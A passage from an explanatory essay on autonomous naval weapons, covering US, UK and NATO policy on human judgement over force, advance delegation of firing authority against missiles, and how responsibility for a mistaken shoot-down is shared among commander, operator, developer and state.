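Warship status may matter less for a boat that explodes on impact, like the ones that hit Bandar Abbas in 2026. Cheema and Sarandinaki treat a USV as a platform that carries weapons, but a boat destroyed in its own attack works more like a torpedo, which no one expects to have a crew. The law of war still applies to whoever chose the target.

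### What the weapons policies require

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. The version issued in January 2023 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

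The directive allows autonomous weapons and does not require a person to approve each shot. A weapon must keep within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Weapons that defend a crewed ship against sudden or overwhelming attack are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them and they target objects such as missiles, not people. The 2023 version added a similar exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vessels.

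American officials have explained at UN talks that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. They add that judgement can cover decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not mean manual control.

Britain takes a similar approach but words it differently. The defence ministry's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can meet this requirement by supervising the weapon live or by setting limits beforehand. The ministry later turned its AI principles into working requirements in JSP 936.

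NATO agreed six principles for military AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024. The accountability principle requires clear human responsibility. The governability principle requires suitable interaction between people and machines, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The principles do not specify how much control each weapon needs, so allies in one task group may apply different standards.

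The British campaign group Article 36 made the stricter-sounding idea of "meaningful human control" prominent in 2013. Van Diggelen and colleagues say people need such control to be responsible and accountable for what a system does. No treaty defines it, but advocates generally want the person to understand the weapon, know enough about the target and surroundings, and be able to intervene in time.

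In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact version of meaningful human control, with two conditions. A system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons, such as the presence of civilians, and the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and accepted responsibility for it. The American standard requires that people be able to exercise judgement at some suitable point, and the philosophers' version also requires that this judgement govern what the weapon does.

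### When the operator has seconds

In the earlier air-defence example, an officer had 35 seconds to decide about an incoming missile. Suppose the same missile flies just above the waves, so the radar detects it only nine kilometres away, 30 seconds before it arrives. If the agents and the defending missile take as long as before, the officer has five seconds to decide and the ship has no time to turn. Van Diggelen and colleagues mention Goalkeeper, a gun system that defends ships against missiles, as a case of extreme time pressure and high risk.

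The argument for delegating authority in advance is that the ship could be sunk while a weapon waits for approval to fire. The commander can decide earlier, with more time and advice, what the weapon may fire at. For the next half hour, for example, the weapon might be allowed to fire at any object in the northern sector that is heading for the ship below 50 metres and faster than 250 metres per second. Under those limits, software with reliable altitude data would not have fired at the airliner that Vincennes shot down, because the airliner was climbing to its cruising height and was already too high. A friendly jet returning low and fast could meet every condition, so the commander would also have to keep friendly aircraft out of the sector or suspend the authority.

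Critics object that approval can become a formality. An officer with five seconds cannot check whether a track is a missile, so requiring their approval gives a later inquiry someone to hold responsible but adds little judgement. The officers who tested Rolls-Royce's ACE said they lacked the information to justify an approval even with far more time. The objection is sound, but it applies to last-second approval rather than to advance delegation.

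The reply is that the commander exercises real judgement when setting the limits. Setting limits beforehand meets both the American and British standards. It can also meet the philosophers' version of meaningful human control if the commander understands how the weapon applies those limits, but it does not meet any version that requires a person to assess each target.

The reply is strong only while the commander's knowledge is current. Suppose unexpected friendly aircraft cross the sector at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that at least one crosses while the authority is in force is about 5% if it lasts half an hour and about 91% if it lasts 24 hours. If a captain signs the same limits every morning without checking the air plan, the approval is still a formality, just one completed earlier. The authority should therefore expire quickly, and renewing it should require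 a fresh check of who is in the area.

Advance delegation also suits missiles better than most other targets. A missile has no crew, moves unlike almost anything else, and leaves no time for a warning. A small boat approaching a harbour may be an attacker or a family with a broken radio. An officer usually has time to call it or fire a flare, so extending the same authority to small boats would give up judgement the officer could still use.

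### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose a USV under delegated authority shoots down a friendly helicopter. Responsibility could fall on several people at once:

| Who | Answers mainly for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Choosing the weapon, its limits and when to activate it | Knew that helicopters used the sector but did not exclude it |
| Operator | Supervising with the time and information available | Saw the helicopter's identity and had 20 seconds to stop the shot |
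| Developer | Building what the contract required and disclosing known faults | Knew the software misread slow aircraft but told nobody |
| State | The acts of its armed forces, and the review and testing of weapons | Approved the weapon without testing it near helicopters |

Cheema and Sarandinaki argue that uncrewed vessels do not create a gap in responsibility, because people decided to build the vessel, gave it a purpose, set its limits and launched it, and the state gave those people their authority. An IMO working group followed the same reasoning in April 2023, when it said that someone should always be responsible for a ship, however autonomous, and should always have the means to intervene. The group also accepted that one master may be responsible for several uncrewed ships.

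Even when somebody is answerable, the blame may still be unfair. Operators are the easiest to blame because they were on watch when the mistake happened. Yet an operator who had five seconds to act and a screen that labelled the contact "missile" may have done nothing wrong. A navy should judge operators by what they could have known and done in the time they had. If that was very little, it should examine the decisions made above them.

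Developers are harder to hold liable. In the United States, a 1988 Supreme Court decision often protects military suppliers from claims over design faults if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. The disclosure condition gives suppliers a reason to report faults. But specifications for trained software are seldom precise about how it will behave in unlisted situations, so it is uncertain how well the protection would apply.

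The state's responsibility is the most dependable, because it does not require proof of which individual was at fault. A government can pay compensation even if each person behaved reasonably. It cannot criminally punish anyone for a mistake that nobody intended or could have foreseen, and some people regard that as the strongest moral objection to autonomous weapons. The same problem arises when a well-trained crew aboard a ship makes an honest mistake. Autonomy makes it more common by spreading a decision across more people, some of whom finished their part years before the weapon was fired.
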